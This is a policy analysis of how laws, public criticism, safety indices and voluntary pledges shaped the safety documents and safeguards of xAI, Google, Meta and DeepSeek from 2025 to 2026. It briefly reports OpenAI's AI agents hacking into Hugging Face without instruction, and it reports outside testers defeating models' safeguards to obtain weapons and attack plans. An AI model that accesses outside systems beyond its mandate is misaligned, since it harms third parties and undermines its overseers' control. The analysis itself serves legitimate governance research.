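An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers general systems like Grok as well as apps built for the purpose. Under the test reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the provider of a general system breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct reported misuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

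After January 2026 xAI could hardly argue that this misuse of Grok was unforeseeable. But for adults the ban covers images of "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities", so it may not cover pictures that put a woman in an ordinary bikini, which were a large part of what users requested in the original trend.

On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament cited in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition more than enforcement of the Digital Services Act. But the ban fills a gap because it applies to the AI system itself, while the Act's risk assessments concern the platform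 that spreads the images.

### What carries over to catastrophic misuse

This case was unusually well suited to legal pressure. The people in the pictures could recognise themselves, complain and sue, and anyone on X could see what Grok had produced. Sharing such images was already a crime in several countries. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen does so in private, and there may be no victim until an attack. Ofcom's powers probably would not have covered Grok 4's answers about nerve agents in July 2025, unless Grok had found them by searching the web or users had shared them with each other.

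Country-by-country restrictions would also work badly against weapons. They can make a company comply with local law on intimate images, but someone who gets help with a weapon in one country can carry out an attack in another.

In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's public account first and left other ways of generating sexualised images open. These uneven restrictions are relevant because xAI's weapons filters may also cover only some of its services.

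The power to demand information could be even more useful for weapons than it was for images, because journalists and researchers could count Grok's pictures but cannot see how often a company's filters miss dangerous requests. A regulator with Ofcom's power to demand records could find out, provided the law covered private conversations with a chatbot and the regulator had staff who could judge the chatbot's answers.

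## New laws as another explanation for the changes

The laws that regulators used over Grok's sexualised images mostly did not cover help with weapons. Separate laws on advanced AI models do cover it, and they took effect while xAI and Google were changing what they published. No law required a safety report when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but California and the European Union both required one when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Companies might therefore have published some of the documents that critics could claim as a success even if no one had criticised them.

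### What the laws require

| Measure | Takes effect | Documents | Safeguards | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models, with the safety chapter of the code of practice | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each model, mainly for the European Commission | Protections that keep the risks acceptable and withstand jailbreaks | The Commission, with fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
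| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A public framework, and a public report by the launch of each new frontier model | Whatever the company promises in its own framework | The state attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The state attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

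The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard the models against theft and test them, including with adversarial tests. The Act gives little detail, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Google agreed at the end of July 2025 to sign the whole code. xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright.

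That chapter requires more than the Seoul commitments did. A company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must usually have outside evaluators test the model. But the company reports mainly to the Commission, and has to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. So Google could comply without telling the public who had tested Gemini.

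California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is almost the reverse, because it requires companies to inform the public but sets no standard for safeguards. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do both in a model card. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

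The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it close to California's law, and the amended version does not include the ban. No company has yet had to publish anything under the act. Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

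### The dates side by side

| Document | Date | Earlier criticism | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model cards | 16 and 28 April 2025 | Press reports of the missing card | No duty in force |
| xAI's first full framework and the Grok 4 card | 20 August 2025 | Barak and Marks in July | EU duties 18 days old, but not yet binding for Grok 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro card and report | November 2025 | The parliamentarians' letter in August | EU duties in force |
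| xAI's second framework | 30 December 2025 | Stein-Perlman's critique in August | SB 53 two days away |
| xAI's third framework | 30 June 2026 | Unclear | SB 53 in force, EU fines 33 days away |
| Grok 4.5 card | 14 July 2026 | Unclear | SB 53 required a report by the launch on 8 or 9 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon card and report | October 2026 | Unclear | SB 53 in force, EU fines possible |

xAI published its framework and the Grok 4 card five weeks after Marks's post and three weeks after it agreed to sign the EU chapter. The order of events fits either cause, or both. The details of the law help a little. The EU gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before 2 August 2025, so xAI did not yet have to report on Grok 4, and even then it would have reported mainly to the Commission. The law therefore explains the framework better than it explains the public model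 card. It hardly explains the first weapons filters at all, since a user noticed those on 15 July, more than two weeks before xAI agreed to sign.

The December framework is a much clearer case. xAI dated it two days before SB 53 took effect and stated that it complied with the act, but did not mention the EU code. The law almost certainly prompted this revision, although xAI already had a framework to revise.

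The third framework, which took effect in June 2026, looks like a response to the EU. Its new references to "acceptable" risks, "risk tiers" and harmful manipulation match the vocabulary of the EU code. The code calls for measurable tiers, yet xAI published no numbers. It may have given the Commission a fuller version, which would explain why SpaceXAI later cited thresholds that readers could not find. If so, the regulator got more information under the code while the public got less.

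Google published its April 2025 cards before any of these duties applied, so the law does not explain them unless Google was preparing early. No law required Google to name its outside testers when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, and the parliamentarians' letter remains the better explanation for why it did. The EU probably had more influence on the Argon report of October 2026. Google called it a "Safety & Security Report", which is close to the code's name for the report that signatories must write. The code also requires companies to describe their safeguards, which would explain the report's long chapter on them.

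Dates alone cannot rule out that new laws and public criticism both contributed to a change. A company that expects a law may start work months early, and one that has just had bad press may take more care over a document it had to write anyway.

### Late and missing reports under the new laws

The Seoul commitments left open what counts as deploying a model. SB 53 defines it as making the model available to others, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An "experimental" release that anyone can use would fit that exception poorly.

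Companies have not always met the new standard. SpaceXAI released its card for Grok 4.5 late and appears to have missed the legal deadline, unless it had already published the required summary elsewhere. Google did not mention outside evaluators in its February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although SB 53 requires large developers to say how much such evaluators were involved. Google may have published this information elsewhere or not considered the model a substantial change from Gemini 3 Pro. It is unclear whether California's attorney general examined either case.

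Watchdogs have begun to use the act. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. When the same group complained in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for a framework, it could only embarrass the company. Now a broken promise in a published framework can lead to a penalty, though a million dollars is a small sum for these companies. The act's effect will depend largely on how California implements it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the state's choices will have consequences around the world.

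### Why a legal duty may produce vaguer promises

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In autumn 2025 xAI sold two models that failed its rule on lying, and it faced no penalty. The same conduct after 1 January 2026 could have cost it up to $1 million per violation. Six months after that date, xAI removed both of its numerical limits. It may have had other reasons, including the switch to EU terms, but a lawyer would have had good reason to recommend the change. The ban on misleading statements may also have led xAI to promise less in its model cards, where it began to write that filters "may" apply. The ban also gave SpaceXAI a reason to correct the errors in its Grok 4.5 card.

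xAI's conduct under another California law shows how little a reluctant company may disclose. In December 2025 xAI published the summary of training data that this law requires. It listed broad categories such as publicly available internet data and gave the quantity as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", a token being a word or part of one. The company has been fighting the same law in court. In November 2026 it asked an appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to suspend enforcement against it, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law did obtain a document that xAI did not want to publish, but an artist could not learn from it whether Grok had trained on a particular drawing.

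### Did the criticism help to pass the laws?

Critics probably deserve little credit for the laws themselves, given the dates. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and experts began drafting the code that autumn. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 4.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice. On 18 March 2025, a week before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, they published a draft recommending more transparency. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, announced on 9 July that he was adding the publication duties to SB 53. That was the day Grok 4 launched and four days before Marks posted.

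The dispute could still have helped SB 53 in its last stages, since the bill didn't pass the legislature until September. Supporters could point to Grok 4 to show that a leading developer might skip its safety report. Anthropic, where Marks worked, endorsed the bill that month and argued that without it, competition could lead companies to disclose less. It is unclear whether Wiener, the sponsors of the RAISE Act or either governor ever cited Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

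If the criticism had any influence in California, it did not stop lawmakers from weakening the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that they did so after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final act does not. Audits would have provided much of the outside checking that Google's critics wanted, and lawmakers dropped them only weeks after the disputes over Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

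### The senators' letters to OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. This is probably because the act treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

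Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI with a letter dated 9 September. He accused the company of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). He asked 16 questions and demanded internal records by 1 October. He also complained that the outside auditors who investigated the breach had seen too little (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess its models.

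OpenAI replied to both through a spokesperson, who called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and pointed to the report it had already published (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)). This did not address Hawley's complaint about what the report left out. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered his questions by the deadline.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a court-enforceable demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Senate committees can issue subpoenas too, but Hawley began with a letter. A company can answer a letter with a press statement, but it risks court enforcement if it answers a subpoena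 that way.

OpenAI was also asking for legislation. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules with testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. Legislators who threaten a new law put less pressure on a company that says it wants one. But OpenAI could also benefit if national rules replaced those of states like California, which was investigating it.

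### The proposed duty of care

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned in the same week the senators wrote. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Barak and Marks had criticised a competitor in 2025, but Coxon and Hubinger were describing the danger of their own employers' work, so nobody could accuse them of trying to win customers for those companies.

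Within days, Reuters reported on a Senate bill being negotiated by Republican majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators had apparently not agreed on what "reasonable" would mean.

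The bill would go much further than SB 53. Publishing and following a weak framework would not satisfy a company's duty of care. Government auditors could also measure whether safeguards worked, which is step 5 on the five-step scale and the one outsiders know least about. In exchange, the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. If Congress passed a vague duty that the government seldom enforced, the public could lose California's reports and get little in return.

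Rozen attributes the pressure on Congress to AI agents that hacked outside systems and to warnings from researchers who had left leading companies. She does not mention Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Criticism by researchers did help put a federal law on the agenda, but that criticism came from insiders in 2026.

On 14 September President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign the bill. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published principles for a law with a role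 for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that after the elections, Senate Democrats were debating how to act quickly in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. But Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year, and Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development (Mills, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, 2026). In late November the duty of care was still a proposal.

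### Voluntary pledges and binding rules

On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to prevent their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia attended. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI signed.

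The main advantage of such pledges is speed. The companies signed this one less than three weeks after Hawley's investigation began, when the Senate had not yet agreed on a draft. A pledge can also cover what a law has missed. SB 53 does not require independent auditors and did not apply to the Hugging Face attack, but the accord addresses both subjects. And companies can revise a pledge as the technology changes, whereas a threshold fixed in law may be out of date within a year or two.

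Pledges can also make laws easier to pass. Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework before California required large developers to publish one, so legislators did not have to prove that the practice was possible. The companies that had kept their promise also had a reason to support the law, because it bound competitors that had not.

The case against pledges is largely that earlier ones were not enforced. xAI and Google both fell short of the Seoul commitments, and neither was penalized. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the new accord in terms that would also fit the Seoul text. The companies also have influence over Trump, who would have to enforce the accord. Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI at the meeting, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a Trump-aligned political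 committee.

A pledge may also delay a law. Trump had said two weeks before the 2026 accord that no new rules were necessary, and the accord let him say he had acted. Frontier developers signed the Seoul commitments when several governments seemed likely to legislate, so they had some reason to expect that broken promises would lead to stricter rules. That threat is weaker under the 2026 accord while the president who signed it opposes a federal law.

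## What the cases share and where they differ

The developers in these cases faced different critics, with different demands and very different powers. The table compares the developers' responses on the five-step scale, which runs from no response (step 1) to stronger safeguards measured by outsiders (step 5).

| Case | Critics | Main demand | What outsiders could check | Leverage | Highest step reached |
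|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, 2018 | Two researchers, one of them at Microsoft | Fewer errors on darker-skinned women | The product | Reputation with customers | 5 |
| Amazon, 2018 to 2021 | AI researchers, the ACLU, members of Congress | No sales to police, and results of bias tests | The product | Reputation, then mass protests | Unclear, though Amazon paused sales to police |
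| xAI and Grok 4, 2025 | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, a LessWrong user | Safety test results, and refusal of dangerous requests | Documents and simple requests | Reputation, with new laws approaching | 3, with brief or partial signs of 4 and 5 |
| Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Journalists, PauseAI, British parliamentarians | Reports on time, and named testers | Documents | Reputation | 4, for one model |
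| DeepSeek and R1, 2025 | Anthropic's leaders, a House committee, CAISI | Mixed: safeguards, data, censorship, chips | The downloaded model | Export controls, which better safeguards would not have lifted | 2, with signs of 5 for direct requests |
| xAI and sexualised images, 2026 | Regulators, state attorneys general, campaigners | An end to the images | The product | Fines, blocks and lawsuits | 5, in a limited form |

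Whether outsiders could check a problem themselves predicts the outcome better than who complained. Anyone with an account could show that a face classifier had failed, that Grok would undress a stranger, or that Grok 4 would answer a plain request about chemical weapons. In all three cases the companies changed the product. Google's critics had only documents to go on, and they obtained documents rather than product changes. Official standing mattered less than one might expect. Members of Congress failed to get Amazon's bias tests, while three companies improved their products after two researchers tested them with a set of photographs.

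DeepSeek is the exception. Anyone can download and test R1, but the company had little to gain from satisfying its American critics. Companies therefore seem to fix a visible fault only if they also have something to lose. The six cases suggest this but differ in too many ways to prove it.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute grades several developers at once, about twice a year. The summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" as one of the index's purposes.

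The institute collects evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire. Outside experts give the company a letter grade in each of six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0) and averages the experts' grades in each area. The overall score is the average of the six areas, and only part of it concerns catastrophic misuse.

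xAI received a D (1.23) in the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The reviewers finished grading on 9 July, the day xAI launched Grok 4, so this grade describes the company before the dispute. It scored slightly lower in December 2025, still a D, and received an F (0.65) in July 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh.

xAI's grades for the six areas give mixed evidence on whether it ignored its critics. Its risk assessment grade rose from F to D after it began publishing model cards, and slipped only to D- in 2026. Over the same year, its governance grade fell from C- to F and its information sharing grade from C+ to D. So xAI improved somewhat in the area closest to Barak's and Marks's complaint but got worse in most others. Even in risk assessment, one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "gaping holes",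 including a lack of tests on whether Grok could automate AI research.

The 2026 grade was also out of date when it appeared. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Grok 4.5 and xAI's third safety framework came out. It gave reviewers the dangerous-capability results for Grok 4.1, although xAI had published the Grok 4.20 card in April.

Google DeepMind rose from C- (1.76) to C (2.08) during 2025 and stayed there, scoring 2.01 in July 2026. DeepSeek went from F (0.37) to D (1.02) and back to F (0.47). Its latest grading sheet lists no tests of biological, chemical or hacking risk for its V4 model, which suggests that the safety report on R1 did not lead to regular reporting.

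### Can one edition be compared with the next?

The panel had six reviewers in July 2025, eight in December and seven in July 2026. The panel is small and each reviewer is free to weigh the evidence differently, so replacing one or two can change a grade.

The institute also changed what it measured, from 33 indicators to 35 and then 37. In July 2025 it told DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release. The December edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), dropped two tests of resistance to attack, one of which had covered DeepSeek, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and used a different set of safety tests instead. The institute also gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation for the first time. DeepSeek's rise that month could reflect those changes as much as anything the company did.

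Anthropic scored between 2.64 and 2.67 in all three editions, a rough sign that the scale itself moved little. xAI's loss of 0.58 points is therefore probably too large to be an effect of the method. Google's gain of 0.25 points over the year is weaker evidence that the parliamentary letter had an effect, because OpenAI gained 0.18 without one.

Axios noted that several reviewers are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may lower everyone's grades, but they don't obviously explain why one lagging developer rose while another fell. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that run them can add their own protections. That objection would also apply to DeepSeek.

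The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and pointed to growing participation. Participation rose from three of seven companies in July 2025 to five of eight in December, then levelled off at five of nine in July 2026. xAI answered both times in 2025 but not in 2026, when Meta answered for the first time in these three editions.

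### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

Meta improved less than its change in rank suggests. Its score rose from 1.10 in December 2025 to 1.32 in July 2026. But it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai both fell below 1.10.

Meta did change some of its practices, though. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes as the first of a new family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* the same day. Meta added detail to its safety framework on how someone might misuse a model, and issued a long safety report on Muse Spark. According to that report, the model without safeguards reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and the safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta also offered outsiders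 rewards for finding flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

In July 2025 the institute urged Meta to publish its risk tests in upcoming model cards, and in December it asked for fuller cards and a completed questionnaire. Meta then did all of this, but at least two things besides the institute's criticism could explain it. California had required a risk report with each new frontier model since January, and the institute's reviewers linked Meta's change of attitude to a change of leadership. The questionnaire is the least important item but the easiest to credit to the index, since no law required Meta to fill it in.

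Meta was less willing to follow advice that would have restricted its products. In December the institute had recommended more caution about releasing model weights. On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of what it called the most capable American open-weight model (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). There is some evidence to the contrary: when Meta updated Muse Spark in September, it held back the most powerful reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Delaying a feature is a bigger sacrifice for a company than publishing a report, though Meta expected this delay to be short.

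Meta's grades rose in four of the six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, though the institute had just added safety incidents and military use to that area. Meta's safety reports drew no campaign comparable to those against xAI and Google, yet its documents improved about as much as theirs did. This makes it harder to credit the campaigns for what xAI and Google published.

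### Transparency scores that rose and then fell

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies on what they disclose. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point, and many concern training data, energy use and customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

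Much of the rise in 2024 was a direct result of the scoring. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A year later, Mistral had lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Google 6. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

It is tempting to conclude that companies disclosed more while the index was new and then lost interest. But the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. A company could have disclosed exactly as much as before and lost points. The 2025 average also includes newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14. (The researchers scored Grok 3, so xAI's result predates its first model card.)

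Two other facts are better evidence that the effect faded, because they don't depend on the new questions. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to seven, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had shared before. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

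Scoring still seems to work for particular disclosures. Wang and colleagues found that eleven of sixteen companies published nothing about how they protect their model weights. In 2025, eight of the thirteen companies in the transparency index published such information, and Wan and colleagues write that their project prompted some of them to do so. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

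### Safeguards a year after the criticism

Neither index gives much information about how hard a product is to misuse. The most direct evidence is a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), which estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably defeat four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 was the weakest and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next weakest, both at under $300. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI put the cost of defeating either at more than $14,000.

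The two weak models came from companies that critics had named in 2025, and the two strong ones came from the employers of Marks and Barak. xAI's safeguards were still well behind those of the two researchers' employers a year later, which makes it less likely that the researchers were only trying to win customers. The criticism had also not closed the gap. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 reported that the model complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, but the model came last in an outside comparison two weeks later.

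FAR.AI ran no such comparison in 2025, so both companies may have improved from an even weaker position. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 4 have since appeared, with better results or more detailed safeguard reports from their developers. FAR.AI warns that its test is a minimum standard and that passing it does not make a model secure. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, got past the safeguards of Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude in November 2026 and obtained plans for attacking a power grid and building an explosive device.

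### Why documents changed more than safeguards

Effort and visibility explain much of the difference between the cases, because a model card is easy to produce and easy to see, while strong safeguards are neither. Companies' disclosures fit this account. Wan and colleagues found that eight of thirteen companies listed the protections they had trained into their models, but only three reported how well those protections worked.

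But cost cannot be the whole reason. xAI added crude filters to Grok 4 within days, and FAR.AI found that each weakness it exploited has a defence that another developer already uses. Google can afford such defences. Anthropic and OpenAI built strong safeguards even though customers could hardly see the difference, so they must have had a motive other than visible credit. They may have believed their own warnings about biological weapons, or felt bound by their safety frameworks.

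Another explanation is that companies mostly did what critics asked, and critics mostly asked for documents. None of the parliamentarians' three demands to Google concerned safeguards, and a year later Google was publishing its documents on time while selling a model whose safeguards FAR.AI could defeat cheaply. When critics complained about the product, as they did over face classifiers and sexualised images, companies changed it. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, because Amodei complained about missing safeguards and the company's visible response was mainly a report.

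This explanation is hard to separate from the one about visibility, because critics ask for documents largely because documents are easy to see. FAR.AI's ranking makes a weak safeguard about as easy to see as a missing model card, and FAR.AI published it with a minimum standard for developers to meet. If Grok and Gemini do much better in later rounds, poor visibility and the wrong demands probably caused the earlier lack of progress. If they don't, cost or indifference is more likely.

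Companies also differ in what they have to lose, which explains their replies to critics better than it explains what they fixed. Google, which had a good reputation to protect, answered its critics quickly, while xAI ignored reporters' questions. But reputation was not enough to produce strong safeguards, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's were not much closer to Claude's than to Grok's.

The transparency scores suggest why it didn't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Google could avoid the worst headlines by publishing a reasonable model card, and before July 2026 no public ranking would have embarrassed it over its weaker safeguards. A company that no longer minds coming last is even harder to influence. xAI may have been such a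 company when it stopped answering the institute's questionnaire.

### Are these cases a biased sample?

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened. Criticism that a company quietly accepted, or that everyone ignored, may never have made the news. These cases could therefore make criticism look more or less effective than it usually is. Researchers like to retell Gender Shades because it worked, and journalists covered Grok because xAI behaved so badly.

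The two indices reduce this problem because their organisers choose companies for their size or the quality of their models. They show no overlooked group of developers that became leaders in safety because of public scoring. Several companies improved particular disclosures, but the average transparency score fell on a harder test, and no developer has scored above C+ in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index. The indices have their own bias, since ten of the 23 companies that the transparency researchers approached, including Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part, and the AI Safety Index leaves out smaller developers.

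OpenAI published its late card for Deep Research with far less outcry than xAI faced over Grok 4. Developers may therefore publish late cards even without a scandal, so a study of scandals alone would overstate the critics' influence.

### Does private pressure leave no trace?

Public criticism may get the credit for changes that private pressure caused, because outsiders seldom hear when a researcher phones a friend at another company, a customer threatens to leave, or an employee refuses to approve a launch. IBM's quick update to its face classifier, after the auditors warned the company privately, is a likely example.

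Some private pressure leaves a record. Before publishing the 2025 transparency index, the researchers sent all thirteen companies their provisional scores and invited them to respond. The companies corrected or added information on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. Some of that increase only corrected the researchers' mistakes, but the companies also had a strong incentive to disclose more before publication. As with the face-classifier auditors' warning, publication was almost certain to follow the private message, so it makes little sense to treat private and public pressure as alternatives.

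Private pressure also makes it harder to tell why a change happened, more than whether it happened. If a customer or an employee had persuaded xAI or Google to build safeguards as strong as Anthropic's, FAR.AI would have measured them regardless of the cause. Private pressure may have kept the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from being even weaker, but by July 2026 it had not made either model's safeguards as strong as the leaders'.
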